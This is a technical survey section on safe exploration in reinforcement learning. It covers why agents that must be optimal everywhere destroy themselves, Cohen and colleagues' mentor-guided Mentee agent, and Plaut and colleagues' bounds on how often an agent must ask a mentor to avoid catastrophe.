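### Why an agent should not try everything itself

When an agent has only one run and mistakes are permanent, it can't recover from a gamble that goes wrong. Cohen and colleagues give a short proof that an agent built to become optimal everywhere ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

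Suppose an agent tries some course of action n times and then gives it up for good. A second environment could match the true one until the agent tries that course once more, and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent would see the same things there, so it would also give up and miss the reward. An agent that must become optimal in both environments therefore can't give up, whatever n is. It keeps trying everything that remains possible, including whatever might destroy it, until it is destroyed or nothing can destroy it any more.

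An agent can avoid this fate if it does not have to be optimal everywhere. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that can take a certain reward of 0.5 per step or try an action that has so far given no reward but might start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the action never giving a reward. After a failed attempt at step 100, that probability has risen to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent stops trying. This seems sensible, but it is only as safe as the agent's prior beliefs, because an agent that underestimates a danger will not avoid it.

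Their own agent, Mentee, explores only by handing control to a mentor. The probability that it does so depends on how much it expects to learn from what the mentor does. Because its initial beliefs have finite entropy, it can learn only a finite amount, so the probability of handing over control goes to zero. In the long run, Mentee's expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's.

This theorem does not make Mentee safe. Cohen and colleagues point out that it can still generalize badly and destroy itself while acting on its own. The comparison with the mentor also starts from Mentee's current situation, so Mentee matches the mentor perfectly if it is already in a trap that the mentor couldn't escape either.

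A mentor can be useful even if it is bad at the task. Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 0.2 probability of being a trap, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps and collected more reward than the mentor did. It also collected more than three agents designed to explore everything, which kept exploring until they fell into traps.

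A mentor could also watch and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues would prefer this if they could trust the mentor to recognize danger, since it interferes less. But people avoid many complicated, dangerous sequences of actions only because they never think of them, and they might not see the danger if an agent proposed one.

### How many questions

In a finite MDP, an agent can use a mentor's answers without a rule for judging which states are similar. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent by Kosoy that takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take it there. If the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action, the agent's total loss is finite. An agent that never sees the same situation twice has to use the mentor's answers from one situation in another.

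Plaut and colleagues state in their 2024 paper what this requires. Let π(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and let μ(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids a catastrophe there. Their condition, local generalization, is

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

If L = 0.5, an agent that uses the mentor's answer from a situation 0.1 away adds at most 5 percentage points to its risk.

This is a smoothness condition, but it applies only to actions that the mentor actually takes, so it can be much milder than requiring a smooth safety function. For example, a robot near a cliff falls if it takes a two-metre step forward from less than two metres away. Suppose a daring mentor takes this step at 2.01 metres from the edge. An agent that copies the mentor at 1.99 metres falls, so L must be at least 50, and larger still if the mentor also takes the step from closer to two metres. At the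 same cliff, a cautious mentor takes the step only from three metres or more and otherwise stands still. L = 1 is then enough, because an agent would fall only if it copied the step from a position more than a metre away.

Even under this condition, asking only a few questions is not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks goes to zero, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one. In the proof, many tiny risks add up. Suppose there are a million rounds, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and L = 1. The interval is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, while the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 0.00005 in the middle. Knowing the safe action in one section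 doesn't help the agent predict it in the next, so an agent that asks 1,000 questions can know the answer in at most 1,000 sections. In the rest it guesses wrong about half the time, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of 0.000025 each. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

To rule out such cases, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. An example is the class of rules of the form "brake if the distance is below some number". For some classes, including this one, they also assume that the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in small regions. The agent keeps a weight for each policy in the class, or in a finite approximation of it, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks for help in two cases:

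- at random, with a fixed probability, to keep the weights accurate;
- whenever the policy that it has picked proposes an action that the mentor has not chosen in any sufficiently similar situation.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how bad each one can be. The agent doesn't need to know L.

Over T rounds with n features per input, the agent's survival probability falls below the mentor's by at most order T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T. This bounds the total loss over the whole run, and it goes to zero as T grows. The share of rounds in which the agent asks a question also goes to zero, but very slowly, because the probability of a random question alone is T^(−1/(4n+2)).

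| Features n | Random questions in a million rounds | Rounds until random questions fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 4 | 464,000 | 10³⁶ |

A robot that makes ten decisions a second completes a million rounds in about 28 hours. With one feature, its mentor would have to answer a question every second. With four features, the mentor would make nearly half the decisions, and the bound on the agent's risk would still be above 1 if every constant in it were 1. The theorem establishes that an agent can become self-sufficient without giving up safety, but human mentors could not practically answer questions this often.

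The 2024 model also leaves out much of the problem of delayed danger, because it compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, even if the agent's own actions led to situations the mentor would never have reached. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could achieve high reward with few questions in an MDP with irreversible actions and only one attempt. Their 2025 follow-up answers yes, under standard assumptions from online learning and again by transferring knowledge between similar states. Both the total reward lost and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, even with infinitely many states.

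A bound on lost reward also limits the risk of traps, though less directly than a bound on catastrophes. If the agent had a fixed chance of falling into a low-reward trap in the first half of a run, no matter how long the run was, its expected loss would grow in proportion to the run's length, which the theorem rules out. The bound could still allow a disaster just before the end of a run, when little reward is left to lose, or one that harms somebody without lowering the agent's reward.

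### When nobody knows a safe way

All of these methods rely on a safe policy or a competent mentor, which may be missing where exploration matters most, because a place where somebody already knows how to behave safely has already been explored to some extent.

The known safe policy does not have to perform well. DOPE worked with baselines that used a fifth of the permitted cost, and Mentee learned from a mentor that moved at random between the traps. For many machines, doing nothing is a safe policy. A rover can stay parked, and a drone can stay on the ground. But doing nothing is not safe for a drone in the air or a car on a motorway, and a parked rover still needs a linking rule or a mentor before it can safely set off.

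Using simulators or old recordings replaces one hard requirement with another. Wendl and colleagues say a simulator can provide safe priors if its error has a known limit in every state. Someone has to supply this limit, which is no easier to justify than a Lipschitz constant. Recordings require someone to have already run the machine, and collecting 2 million transitions means running it extensively.

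Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor has a 0.01% risk of catastrophe per round, its chance of surviving a million rounds is about e^(−100), so an agent that suffers a catastrophe early still satisfies the guarantee. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists it may be better to avoid the application.

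Their examples are a doctor who supervises an automated doctor and a driver who can take over from a self-driving car. People already do both jobs, and the agent has to learn to do them with less help. By contrast, a mentor on Earth guiding the first rover in an unmapped cave sees only what the rover's sensors pick up, and may be no better able than the rover to predict whether the floor ahead will hold.
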